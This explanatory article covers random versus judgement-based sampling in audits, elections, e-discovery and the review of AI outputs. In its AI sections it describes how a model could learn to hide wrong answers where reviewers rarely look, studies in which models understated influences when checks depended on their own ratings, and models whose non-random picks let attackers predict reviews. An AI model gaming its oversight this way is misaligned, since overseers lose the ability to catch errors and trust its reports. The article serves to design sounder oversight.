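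*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) used this programme to measure how an audit affects later behaviour. The data covered 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*, a summary by the Brazilian institution IDP. Because the lottery had picked some municipalities more than once, the researchers could test whether those audited before were less corrupt at their next audit. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely.

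Because the municipalities were drawn at random, the researchers did not have to worry that auditors had gone to the most corrupt places first. But the 8% is the effect of having been audited, not of the whole lottery. Mayors of municipalities that had not been audited before also knew they might be drawn, and if that risk already made them more careful, the comparison leaves out this benefit. It also doesn't show whether audits of hand-picked municipalities would have reduced corruption by more or less.

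Brazil's federal audit office, the CGU, still audits municipalities and covered 374 of them in 2025, but that total does not show how many it chose by lottery. The method matters to mayors, because those whose municipalities have low risk scores have less to fear when the office selects by score.

### When the items keep arriving

Freezing works for an election, which ends on a known date. Someone overseeing a continuing process often cannot wait for it to end. Suppose a reviewer has to inspect goods before they leave a warehouse, and a clerk writes the invoices throughout the day. If she had published a seed in January, the clerk could work out, before he wrote invoice 4,052, whether she would check it.

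An auditor could make a new public draw each evening for that day's invoices, if the evidence will still be there when she checks. The evidence won't last for a surprise visit or a drug test, so she has to know the selection before the other party does, which requires a secret.

She can still prove afterwards that she didn't choose:

1. In January she picks a long random number, called a *key*, and publishes its hash but keeps the key itself secret.
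2. She then holds a public dice roll to produce a seed.
3. For each invoice, she hashes the key, the seed and the invoice number together, and checks the invoice if the resulting fraction is 0.10 or less.
4. In December she reveals the key. Anyone can confirm that it matches the hash from January and recompute every selection.

The clerk knows the seed but not the key, so he can't predict the checks. He is protected too, because the reviewer must commit to the key before the dice are rolled. Otherwise she could privately try thousands of keys until she found one that spared her friends' invoices.

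However, she cannot prove that her selections were fair until she reveals the key, and then anyone can predict what it would have selected next. A *verifiable random function* solves this problem. It works like a hash with a secret key, but for each item it also produces a proof that anyone can check with a matching public key. The reviewer can prove today that invoice 4,052 was selected fairly without revealing anything about invoice 4,053. Only one result for each item will pass the check, so she can't choose among several.

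She should eventually supply proofs for the invoices she passed over as well. Otherwise she could leave out a friend's invoice that the function had picked, and nobody would know. Both methods also let the reviewer know the selection in advance and sell it, a weakness that a draw after freezing avoids.

### Randomness beacons

A *randomness beacon* is a public service that publishes new random numbers at fixed times. NIST built one that issues a 512-bit number every minute, with a digital signature and a link to earlier numbers that makes later tampering visible. An overseer who uses a beacon doesn't need dice or witnesses. She can announce on Monday that her seed will be the number published at noon on Friday, and close her list of items before then.

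She has to name the exact time in advance. If she could pick any minute between noon and one o'clock after seeing the numbers, she would have sixty samples to choose from.

A beacon also shifts the need for trust to whoever runs it, since an insider who saw Friday's number on Thursday could sell it. Some beacons reduce this risk by dividing the secret among several organisations, so that no small group can work out a number early. A beacon suits frequent draws, such as a daily sample of invoices, but dice are easier to explain when an annual audit has to convince sceptical voters.

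### How public draws fail

The simplest way to cheat is to repeat the draw until it gives the desired result. In the example with ten bad batches among 100, an official who secretly makes five draws has an 87% chance of finding one that misses every bad batch, compared with 33% for a single draw. Rivest rejected letting each precinct roll its own dice partly because local officials might be tempted to reroll until the result was "no audit".

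An official can also get a new draw without rolling the dice again. If nobody has decided beforehand whether to write a batch number as 7 or 007, she can try both after the roll, and a hash will give two unrelated results. Any other detail left unspecified gives her the same opportunity. Colorado's rule prevents this by naming a particular published generator and excluding later versions of it.

Changing the list after the draw has the same effect. Suppose the dice have picked number 10 from a numbered list of batches. If an official then deletes batch 3 as a duplicate, every later batch moves up one place, and the old batch 11 becomes number 10. The dice roll on the video is genuine, so only a copy or a hash of the list from before the draw would reveal the switch.

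The best-known case of a rigged generator comes from the US lottery game Hot Lotto, which drew its numbers by computer. Eddie Tipton was the security director of the association that ran it. According to ABA Journal's *Former lottery security chief and his brother, an ex-judge, charged with rigging*, an investigator's affidavit said that someone had installed extra code after a security firm audited the machine. On three days a year, the code made the machine use an algorithm that Tipton knew. Six large payouts linked to him, from 2005 to 2011, all came from draws on 23 November or 29 December.

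A&E (2022) calls Eddie Tipton's fraud the largest lottery-rigging scheme uncovered in the United States. It involved a ticket worth $16.5 million, and Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017. Fortune (2015) reported that 37 states and territories used random number generators from the Multi-State Lottery Association, where Tipton had worked.

Statistical tests would almost certainly have missed Tipton's fraud, because the machine behaved normally on the other 362 days. The security firm's audit did not help either, because someone could still change the code afterwards. Investigators eventually recovered a generator, repeated the draws and got the same winning numbers. In an election audit, anyone should be able to repeat the selection once the dice have been rolled, but Tipton could work out the numbers before the draw. If the seed had come from public dice, he could not have done so even if he knew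 every line of the code.

Overseers can also draw a sample honestly and then not carry out all the checks. Officers might skip a drawn checkpoint, much as they could override ARMOR's schedules, or an auditor might drop a drawn invoice because it is hard to find. If she drops half of the drawn invoices that are hard to find, a clerk who makes his false invoices hard to find cuts their chance of being checked from 10% to 5%.

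Colorado posts its list of chosen ballots, which makes this harder to hide because anyone can see when a ballot on the list has no reported result. If a county fails to follow the procedure, the secretary of state tells it how to complete an audit, and the county must submit a written plan for doing better at least 90 days before the next election. According to Verified Voting, an organisation that tracks state election rules, a 2024 Colorado law covers cases where a risk-limiting audit is impossible. Counties must then check by hand a random sample of at least 5% of their voting devices, or a percentage of their ballots if they use central counting devices.

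## People choosing which AI outputs to review

A company that uses an AI model usually logs the model's outputs, so its reviewers have a complete list to sample from, which many auditors lack. They could draw a random sample in seconds, but they often review outputs that triggered an alarm or a complaint, or that they chose using their own judgement.

### How organisations choose

Companies publish little about which outputs their staff read. *Black Box Absorption* (2025) describes in general terms how providers of AI models may select logged conversations for review. Automatic classifiers flag some for safety staff. Others reach reviewers because a user complained, or because they look unusual enough to be useful in training. An ordinary-looking conversation that nobody complains about may never reach a person.

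People increasingly review AI-written code only when something goes wrong. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to the companies. It quotes an OpenAI researcher who says that people still read the code about one model generation ago, but that staff now have to ask another copy of the model to read it. At Anthropic, automatic reviews check the work and people step in only for exceptions, according to a post by the creator of its coding tool. The paper also reports that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code rose while human review comments per line fell. This is only a rough measure of reviewers' attention, because they can read code without commenting on it.

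*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compares ways of choosing which AI-labelled texts a person should check. One draws them at random, and another takes those the model was least confident about. A third uses a separate program to predict where the model has gone wrong, and mixes those choices with 10% random ones.

*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a project that combined two of these methods to check details an AI model had extracted from clinical trial plans. Experts read the 40 answers with the lowest confidence scores and agreed with 35 of them. They also read 24 of the remaining answers, drawn at random, and agreed with all of them. Agreement on all 24 is reassuring but weak evidence, since it is compatible with an error rate of up to about 12% among the higher-confidence answers.

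### The elusion test

Lawyers have more experience than most people in sampling what software has rejected. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over its relevant documents, which can mean searching through millions. Software sorts them, and nobody reads most of the ones it discards. In an *elusion test*, lawyers read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones the software missed.

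ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by an association of specialists in this work, says the test is supplementing or even replacing older ways of checking the software. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the manual for a widely used review program, explains that the user sets a confidence level and a margin of error, and the program then draws a random sample of the right size.

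Courts use the test too. The law firm Sidley describes a patent dispute over a cooling fan worn around the neck, in which the two sides argued about whether the plaintiff had handed over all its relevant emails. They eventually agreed to an order requiring the plaintiff to redo part of the search and carry out an elusion test. A hand-picked sample would hardly have settled the argument, because the plaintiff could have picked harmless emails. Even with a random sample, the side that searched the documents also reads the sample, so the other side has to trust it to recognise relevant emails.

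Software that searches for relevant documents can miss many of them even when almost everything it discards is irrelevant. Suppose it finds 2,000 relevant documents and discards 100,000, and lawyers read 385 of the discarded ones, enough for 95% confidence and a margin of five percentage points. They find four relevant documents, or about 1% of the sample, which suggests that the software missed about 1,000 and found only about two-thirds of the relevant documents. Because this estimate is based on only four documents, the true share could be from about 43% to 88%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discarded documents can make a search look more complete than it was. It recommends also sampling the documents people have already read.

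Even when documents are selected at random, reviewers can disagree about what counts as an error. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) analyses a case in which an expert read a random 1,000 of 45,004 documents and judged 73 relevant. A generative AI tool had found 88% of the 73, while an older process that combined software with junior lawyers had found 64%. But the junior lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of those they had accepted. Cormack and Grossman argue that much of the apparent gap between the tools comes from this disagreement, and from counting the junior lawyers' decisions in one process but not the other.

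The elusion test works because the question about each document is simple and people can tolerate a modest error rate. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that these conditions often don't hold for text written by AI. Checking a legal brief can take as much work as writing it, and a single invented citation in a court filing is a different kind of failure from missing 5% of documents. If a firm checked a random 5% of its AI-written briefs, each brief with an invented citation would have a 95% chance of reaching the court unchecked. To catch failures like this, the firm has to check every brief.

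### When software reads everything

AI monitors can read every output, which no human team could do. Someone still has to find out how often the monitors are wrong, and people can do that by reviewing a small sample of the outputs.

*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tested software that removes signs of a person's race from documents so that prosecutors can decide on charges without knowing it. An AI critic assessed 4,879 documents, and a person read 103 of them. Each document had a known chance of selection, about 3.8% for short ones and 0.7% for long ones. Each short document in the sample therefore represented about 26 short documents in the collection, and each long one represented about 140 long ones. The researchers used the person's answers to correct the critic's results for the whole collection.

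People can also review a random sample of the problems an automatic monitor flags, to test whether the flags are correct. *One note in three* (2026) used an automatic panel to look for errors in AI scribes' notes of medical consultations. The panel confirmed 618 errors. A physician then judged 21 of these, drawn at random and mixed with nine suspected errors that the panel had rejected, without knowing which were which. The blinding matters because a reviewer who knows that software has flagged something may be more inclined to see a problem.

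As with recordings of online exams, staff also need to read some unflagged outputs to learn what the software misses. Suppose the software checks 100,000 outputs and flags 500. If staff read 200 chosen at random from the other 99,500 and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that the software missed fewer than about 1,500 bad outputs.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to deciding when to stop reviewing. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below q, a reviewer needs about 3/q checks in a row without an error. If review stops being worthwhile below an error rate of 4.5%, the reviewer needs about 67 clean checks before stopping. If the threshold is 0.85%, the reviewer needs 352. The rule assumes that the checked outputs are typical of the rest, so 67 clean checks on easy outputs would show very little about the overall error rate.

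### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose combining auditors' judgement with random draws. In a *comprehension audit*, auditors working inside an AI company choose a piece of research or software and question the people responsible for it, who have to explain it without help from AI. If nobody can explain an important part, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until someone can.

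The auditors would have a lot of discretion to choose work that is important or new, or that shows signs that nobody reviewed it. Ideally, they would also choose some audits at random, or at random within each department, so that they could follow trends. They could drop a candidate they had picked themselves if a first look suggested that people understood it, but they would have to go ahead with any audit from the required random sample.

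If items are selected at random and a share f of the work would fail an audit, the chance that n audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits are needed, and the last column shows the result of the same formula for their example of 17 audits a quarter.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding a failure | Audits for a 99% chance | Chance that 17 audits find one |
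|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 58% |
| 10% | 22 | 44 | 83% |
| 25% | 9 | 17 | 99% |

Seventeen audits are therefore enough to reveal that staff no longer understand a quarter of the company's work, but they could easily miss a smaller problem. Bodkin and colleagues say auditors would then need to rely more on warning signs. Good judgement about what to audit would raise the chance of finding the problem, but a bias like the one in hand-picked invoices would lower it. If 5% of the work would fail an audit and auditors were half as likely to choose that work as the rest, the chance that 17 audits find a failure would drop from 58% to about 36%.

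Under the proposal, engineers would also get little warning, because with enough notice they could study code they had never read. Auditors would prepare without telling them and hold the meeting soon after announcing it. Nobody seems to have tried these audits yet. They also test people rather than outputs, and an engineer may understand code well without noticing that it is flawed.

### Whether a hand-picked sample is exploitable

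A hand-picked sample of AI outputs gives someone an opening only under three conditions:

- the reviewer's choices follow a pattern;
- the AI system, or the company that supplies it, can perceive whatever drives those choices;
- something rewards acting on it.

People who choose which AI outputs to review probably follow a pattern, as people do in laboratory experiments and auditors do when they sample haphazardly. But nobody seems to have measured these reviewers' habits.

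How much an AI system can detect about human review depends on how people use it. A model that answers each question separately, with no record of earlier reviews, can't time its behavior around checks as a clerk could. But it determines the length, layout, tone and stated confidence of its answers, and reviewers may use these features to choose which answers to check. An *agent*, a model that carries out a long task in many steps, may also be able to detect which steps a person stopped to examine. The supplier can learn the most, because over several months it sees which kinds of work its customers send back.

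A supplier that is paid for unchecked work has an obvious reason to use such knowledge. For a model, the reward could come from training. As Agarwal and colleagues' use of the word "incentive" implies, the model doesn't have to want anything, because training makes behavior that scores well more common.

Suppose half of a model's answers are short and half are long, and reviewers prefer short ones. They read 18% of the short answers and 2% of the long ones, or 10% overall. In training, the model gains 1 point for a convincing but wrong answer if nobody reads it and loses 9 points if somebody does.

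| Kind of answer | Chance of review | Average score for a convincing wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 18% | −0.8 |
| Long | 2% | +0.8 |
| Either, if reviewers choose at random | 10% | 0 |

Training on these scores would make short wrong answers rarer and long ones more common, even if the model had no information that reviewers exist. The same thing could happen without training on the reviews if a company tried several versions of a model and kept the one in which reviewers found the fewest errors. This selection would favor a version that made most of its errors in long answers.

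This mechanism can operate only if the reviews affect training or the choice of version. Automatic scoring that catches the same errors would weaken it. The strength of the effect in practice is unknown.

### One check in every ten

A reviewer who wants to check 10% of an agent's work might divide it into blocks of ten items and check one item in each block, chosen by rolling a die. This keeps her workload steady, but as with any fixed quota, if the agent or anyone else with an interest in the outcome sees the check, they know she won't check the rest of the block.

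The check is equally likely to fall on any of the ten items in a block, so between zero and nine items come after it, with an average of 4.5. Someone who broke the rules only after each block's check could do so about 45 times in a hundred items without any risk.

When a reviewer checks one randomly chosen item in each block of ten, the chance of a check rises with each item that passes unchecked. The first item has a 10% chance of being checked. If the first eight pass unchecked, the ninth has a 50% chance, and if it passes too, the tenth is certain to be checked. The rule therefore protects some items far more than they need, while any items after the check get no protection.

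Larger blocks reduce the problem. If the reviewer checks K items at random in a block of N, an average of

(N − K)/(K + 1)

items come after the last check. With ten checks in a block of a hundred, about 8% of items are safe instead of 45%. Rolling the die separately for every item removes the safe period altogether.

If the agent's work is logged, the reviewer can instead wait until it has finished all ten items before she rolls the die, as with sealed ballots. She keeps her quota, and every item could still be checked. If the agent's actions take effect immediately, such as sending payments, the check may still discourage bad ones, but it comes too late to stop them.

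### A simulated firm that knows the dates

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a firm that must report repeatedly on its own system. They had in mind European rules that require large online platforms to publish regular reports on how they moderate content. The simulation has 12 reporting rounds, and in one version an auditor checks four of them, chosen at random.

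The researchers varied how much the firm knew about the *realised schedule*, the four rounds drawn for audit. When the firm knew this schedule, it reported honestly in those rounds and overstated its results by five percentage points in the other eight. The auditor never caught it in 30 runs.

They then hid the actual schedule and tried two simple strategies. A firm that overstated its results in every round was caught in all 30 runs. So was a firm that guessed which four rounds the auditor would check and was honest only in those. The second firm escapes only if it guesses all four rounds correctly, and there are 495 ways to choose four rounds out of 12.

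Every draw was random, but that did not protect the auditor when the firm knew the result in advance. Even when the dates are secret, a firm can get an overstatement past the auditor by basing its report on fewer records. The auditor allowed for chance error, and the allowance grew from about three percentage points with 1,000 records to about ten with 100, so a five-point overstatement passed even when the auditor checked it. With a rule requiring at least 500 records, the auditor caught this.

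These results come from a simulation whose design guaranteed that the firm that knew the dates would escape. The simulated firms had nothing to gain or lose, did not learn, and did not change their behavior when the auditor caught them. Burnat and Davidson make no claim about how often real firms behave this way. The simulation also included no AI model that could have worked out the dates for itself.

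### Tests with AI models

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI system can learn to exploit a sample that people choose by hand. The closest is a study of what happens when a model's own statements determine what gets checked.

In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer a question and then rate how much each part of the question had influenced the answer. In a question about who should get a job, the parts might include each candidate's race, experience and punctuality. A checker can test a rating by changing that part and seeing whether the answer changes. Checking every part takes a lot of work, so a checker would naturally concentrate on the parts the model rates as important.

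That plan rewards a model for rating every part at zero, because those ratings produce no checks and the model loses no points. Even an honest rating usually loses some points, because the checker tries only three changes for each part. If changing a part really changes the answer half the time, the correct rating is 0.5, but three trials can only give 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. With a penalty equal to the squared difference, an honest rating of 0.5 loses about 0.08 on average.

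Zhang and colleagues first calculated the best ratings for an ideal score-maximizing program:

| How the checker chooses | Share of ratings that are truthful |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the program's own ratings | 63% |
| Without regard to the ratings | 100% |
| 10% of checks without regard to the ratings, the rest in proportion | About 98% |

The researchers then tested five real models. When the prompt listed the expected score for each possible report, the models nearly always chose the best-scoring one, which meant hiding influences under the first rule and reporting truthfully under the second. When the prompt only described the rule, they adapted much less. Over repeated rounds with feedback, their behaviour moved in the predicted direction, but the researchers treat this result as only suggestive.

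The models could therefore follow such an incentive but mostly did not work it out on their own. The study did not train them on their scores, so it doesn't show what such training would do. It also didn't have a person choose any of the checks.

Reviewers commonly read the answers a model is least confident about, as in the clinical trials project, which lets the model's own report influence what they check. If a model loses points only for the errors that people find, it can lose fewer by stating high confidence.

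### The case for judgement

Random selection wastes effort when a reviewer has a good idea where the errors are. Tax auditors found more than three times as much unpaid tax with risk scores as with a random sample. AI outputs also differ in how likely they are to be wrong and how much harm they could do. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that reviewers should also consider whether they could fix an error they found and how long the check would take. An output that is probably wrong but that nobody can correct would then deserve less attention than its risk alone would justify.

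Lijo measured how much it helps to choose well what to check in an October 2026 experiment. The reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results are not direct evidence about people. It checked short briefs, each with nine figures about three companies, and one of the nine figures was wrong. The model could look up lines in the companies' official filings. When allowed only one lookup, it found the wrong figure 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random lookup.

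The test used only 25 briefs, so this result amounts to eight successes, compared with about four expected by chance. Random choices would do this well between 2% and 3% of the time. The reviewer's advantage also seems to have shrunk with more lookups. With three lookups, the reviewer caught 48% of the errors, and by a rough calculation random lookups would have caught about 40%.

In another part of the experiment, the reviewer's judgement failed because Lijo told it that 3% of the briefs contained an error, when 30% did. It looked up nothing in 29 of 40 cases, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. When given the true rate, it checked nearly everything and no errors got through. It corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so errors got through only because it hadn't looked. A person who has come to trust an AI system could easily make the same mistake,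 and she would be unlikely to discover it because she would no longer be reading the outputs that could change her mind.

### A random floor plus targeted checks

An overseer can keep most of the benefit of judgement by giving every output a minimum chance of review and spending the rest of her time where she expects trouble. Zhang and colleagues write a version of this as a formula. If the overseer can make k checks among m items, and the share α of them ignores the model's report, the chance of checking item j is

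αk/m + (1 − α)k × (pⱼ / Σp),

where pⱼ is the importance the model gave the item and Σp is the total for all items. The first part is the *floor*, which no report can lower. An overseer could replace pⱼ with her own suspicion of each item.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs a week, 40 of them bad, and a reviewer has time to read 100. Suppose also that the outputs she picks by judgement are bad twice as often as average, which is roughly the advantage in Lijo's test with one lookup.

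| How she spends 100 checks | Bad outputs found, on average | Lowest chance of review for any output |
|---|---|---|
| All random | 4 | 10% |
| All by judgement | 8 | Possibly zero |
| 50 random, 50 by judgement | 6 | 5% |

With the mixed plan, she finds two fewer bad outputs a week than with judgement alone, but every kind of output has a chance of being checked. She also gets an unbiased estimate of the error rate, as long as she calculates it from only the 50 random checks. If she pooled all 100 checks, she would report 6% when the true rate is 4%.

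The floor has to be high enough for its purpose. In Zhang and colleagues' calculations, 10% of the checks was enough because hiding an influence saved only a fraction of a point. If a reviewer reads 10% of outputs and chooses a tenth of those at random, the floor for each output is only 1%. With a gain of 1 for a bad output that escapes and a loss of 9 for one that is caught, the average gain at that floor would be 0.90. To remove that gain, she would have to raise the loss to 99 or the floor to 10%. If she can do neither, the low floor will deter little, but it will still help her estimate errors and discover new kinds of problem.

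In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) proposes something similar for personal AI agents that work for the same user over a long period and earn more resources and permissions by doing well. Su argues that predictable audits are no better than none against an agent that games them, so the system would choose at random which of an agent's claims to check. A separate random sample would go to a stronger checker, such as a person, to measure how many claims were false. Su simulated the whole design and tested it with parts removed, but did not compare random audits with predictable ones.

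The reviewer has to read every output in the random sample, including the long and boring ones. Otherwise, the outputs she likes least lose their guaranteed minimum chance of review. She should also draw the random sample after the log has closed and keep it separate from the outputs she chooses herself. If someone else needs proof that she did not steer the draw, she can fix the list and the selection rule in advance, as election officials do before they roll their dice.

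## AI models asked to pick the sample

Having an AI model pick the sample seems like an easy way to avoid human habits. A model can consider every item as it arrives, and long or dull ones don't tire it. A company that already uses a model to process customer requests could add a line to the model's instructions telling it to send a random 1% of them to a human reviewer.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, tested whether AI models can pick a random sample, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The instructions said that requests for review "must be selected at random, independently of their content". Each model saw one invented request at a time, without the others, and answered "review" or "auto" (automatic approval).

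### Picking by identifier

Most requests had a *request identifier*, a code that distinguishes one request from another. In the main test, each identifier was a random number written as 32 digits. The digits run from 0 to 9 and then from a to f, so identifiers that begin with 00 are the lowest and those that begin with ff are the highest. The identifiers contain no information about the customer or the request.

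A fair 1% draw would pick about ten requests from the first batch of 1,008. The models picked fewer:

| Model | Requests picked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 9 | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0% |

Luna's total could be due to chance, since a fair draw would pick four or fewer about 3% of the time, but chance almost certainly doesn't explain Claude's and Gemini's totals.

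GPT-6 Sol came close to the target, but it did not pick at random. It picked five of the six requests whose identifiers were in the lowest 1% of the possible range (those beginning with 00, 01 or roughly the lower half of 02). In a fresh batch of 1,008 requests, it picked 17 of the 18 with identifiers that low and none of the other 990, so someone could have predicted its choices from the first few digits with only one error.

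GPT-6 Sol behaved as if it were using something like Rivest's method for election audits, but without the seed from the dice.

A clerk who knew the rule could check a request's identifier before deciding whether to cheat. He could learn the rule without watching the company, by buying access to the same model and testing it himself. Ezaki and colleagues cautiously estimate that finding no reviews among 989 requests in the first batch is compatible with a true review rate of up to 0.37% for such requests. At that rate, 300 bad requests would all escape review 33% of the time, compared with 5% under a real 1% draw. If the true rate is zero, they would always escape.

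### Changes in format and wording

Some systems use identifiers that begin with the time of creation. In September 2026 such identifiers lay about 0.64% of the way up the range, so all of them fell in the lowest 1% and none in the lowest 0.5%. GPT-6 Sol picked 37 of 48 requests with these identifiers when the policy set a 1% sampling rate, and none when the rate was 0.5%. It picked none at either rate when the same identifiers were written with hyphens. A company that added hyphens to its identifiers could therefore go from reviewing most requests to reviewing none.

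Removing the identifier did not make the choices random. In 384 answers without an identifier, the four models picked none of the requests. They also picked none when they were told not to use the identifier or any other part of the request.

Asking several copies of a model may add little if they all see the same identifier. In a separate task, copies in groups of four each decided whether to take part in an activity, with the goal that a third of the group would. When all four saw the same identifier, they made the same decision in 91% of groups for GPT-6 Sol and 88% for Gemini. If each copy had independently taken part with a one-in-three chance, about 20% of groups would have been unanimous. When told to choose at random and independently, the copies were still unanimous in 61% of groups for GPT-6 Sol and 69% for Gemini.

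Ezaki and colleagues note that they ran each study once, mostly with a single wording, and that the companies may change these models without notice. The requests were synthetic, the models had no tools or record of earlier decisions, and no sender tried to exploit the rule. Of the 89 predictions the researchers fixed before collecting the data, 21 failed. For example, the first batch suggested that GPT-6 Sol also favoured identifiers with low final digits, but this second rule failed when tested on new requests. The evidence is strong that Sol used the identifiers in this test, but it could use them differently with another prompt.

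### A patrol that leaves servers unguarded

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked three Gemini models to choose which of four servers, A to D, a security agent should inspect. They told the models to choose each server with equal probability so that an attacker could not exploit the choices. They made 1,024 separate requests to each model.

One inspection cannot protect four servers, so an attacker succeeds 75% of the time even against a perfect draw. If the agent favours some servers, the attacker can choose the one it inspects least, and his chance of success is

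1 − (the smallest of the four inspection rates).

Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70.0% of the time, B 29.7%, A 0.2% and D 0.1%. An attacker who chose D would succeed 99.9% of the time. Across the three models, the attacker's best success rate ranged from 96.6% to 99.9%. Gu and colleagues calculated these rates from the models' choices instead of staging attacks, but an attacker would only need to notice that the agent hardly ever visits one of the servers.

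The same researchers asked Gemini models to write multiple-choice questions, and the correct answer was usually C. Their prompt did not ask for a random position, which could explain the pattern. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, ruled out that explanation for other models by asking for correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. Each of six models wrote 1,000 medical questions, one per request, and all six favoured some positions. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of correct answers at C and 4.5% at A, while GPT-4o put 46.8% at B and 5.5% at D. A student who knew no medicine could pass some exams made up of GPT-OSS-120B's questions by always answering C.

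### Random words and random decisions

These failures may seem odd, because language models use chance all the time. A model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and software draws one at random. This is why the same question can get different answers.

The random draw can be fair and still produce the wrong review rate, because the model's training, not the policy, sets the probabilities. If the policy is to send one request in 100 to a person, the model must give "review" a probability of exactly 1%. If it instead gives "review" 0.01% and "auto" 99.99%, the software will send about one request in 10,000.

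Models asked to choose at random tend to give the most likely answer. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, from 1% to 99%. When the models could reason first and the two probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the more likely letter every time. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 answers. A model that treats a 1% review policy this way will approve everything, because "auto" is the more likely answer for each request. This fits the low review rates of three models in the customer-request test.

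The later stages of training seem to make the problem worse. Gu and colleagues asked two versions of the model OLMo 3 for a random digit from 0 to 9 and looked at the probability each version gave to each digit. The base model, trained only to continue text, gave each digit between 5.7% and 13.6%, not far from the correct 10%. The finished reasoning model gave 69% to the digit 3. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that also found base models better at random numbers than models with further training.

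A model that reasons first can settle on a choice before its final answer is sampled. Once it has written that it will pick 7, it will almost certainly answer "7". In Foster's test, letting the model Qwen3.8 reason doubled its average error from 9 percentage points to 18.

Users can sometimes raise a model's *temperature*, a setting that makes the probabilities of different tokens more equal. This is the wrong correction for a 1% policy, which needs unequal probabilities. Even for an equal choice among ten digits, Gu and colleagues found no temperature at which the answers passed a test of randomness, and at very high temperatures the models often failed to produce a usable answer.

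The problem appears across many tasks. Abaskohi and colleagues gave models 448 sampling problems, repeating each one 100 times per model. Their test was lenient, because a set of answers failed only if a truly random set would do as badly less than once in 10,000 tries. No model passed more than 40% of the problems.

### Likeness to human habits

Some of these faults resemble people's. Gu and colleagues found that models favour particular numbers, such as 7 and 42, perhaps because they are common in the training text. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B answered 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100. The two quiz-writing models whose figures are given above favoured B or C, just as human question writers favour the middle options.

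Models also avoid repeating their last choice when they are shown it. Foster had six models make ten choices in a row between two equivalent options, with their earlier choices listed each time. Five of the six switched on 80% to 99% of steps, compared with 64% for people in the BIG Bell Test. The models also balanced their totals. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained each letter exactly five times, so an opponent who had seen nine of the choices could predict the tenth. By chance, about 12 of the 48 sequences would be balanced this way.

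A model no longer resembles a person when it answers each request separately, because it has no record of its last choice and can't deliberately avoid it. People often choose each option about as often as they should, and much of the pattern in their choices is in the order. The model may instead choose some options far too often, as in the server patrol, or each choice may depend on something in the request.

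An overseer therefore has to test a model differently from a person. Checking GPT-6 Sol's picks for too much switching would probably reveal nothing, because random identifiers arrive in a random order. Sending the same requests twice would be a better test. In the task where copies decided whether to take part, Ezaki and colleagues found that Sol made the same decision about the same identifier 92% of the time, whereas independent draws would have agreed about half the time.

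People also follow unequal probabilities better than models do. Foster notes that people tend to choose each option roughly in proportion to its probability, whereas models with no record of their choices pick the more likely one almost every time.

Thousands of companies may also use the same model and so share its habits when picking samples. An opponent who has studied one human reviewer knows little about her colleagues, but Foster warns that experience against one copy of a model could help an opponent exploit other copies with similar instructions.

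### Lists and random strings

One possible remedy is to ask the model for a list of random numbers instead of one at a time. Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods with 11 models and 15 distributions, such as evenly spread and bell-shaped ones. When each number came from a separate request, ten of the 11 models failed on all 15 distributions. When a single reply contained all 1,000 numbers, the typical model passed on one distribution and the best passed on six.

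The improvement comes because the model can see its earlier numbers and correct for them, which also makes later numbers depend on earlier ones. The tests in this comparison checked how often each value came up but ignored the order. Gu and colleagues found lists that repeated every ten numbers, so anyone who saw the first ten could predict the rest.

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, had more success with an indirect method. They tell the model to write a random string of characters and then calculate its choice from the string. Computers store each character as a number, so the model can add these numbers up. For a 10% review rate, it could review an item whenever the total ends in 0. The string k7Qd gives

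107 + 55 + 81 + 100 = 343,

so the model would not review that item.

The string need not be perfectly random, because adding its characters' numbers together reduces the bias. Suppose a model simulates a coin toss by checking whether the total is even, and each character's number is even 60% of the time. If the characters are independent, the total is even 60% of the time with one character, 52% with two and 50.08% with four.

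With a coin meant to land heads 30% of the time, the method reduced the models' departure from the correct probabilities by 85% to 98%. Two of the five models came close to an ordinary random number generator. The researchers also tried the method in rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns. The model roughly broke even with the method but lost when it was only told to choose at random.

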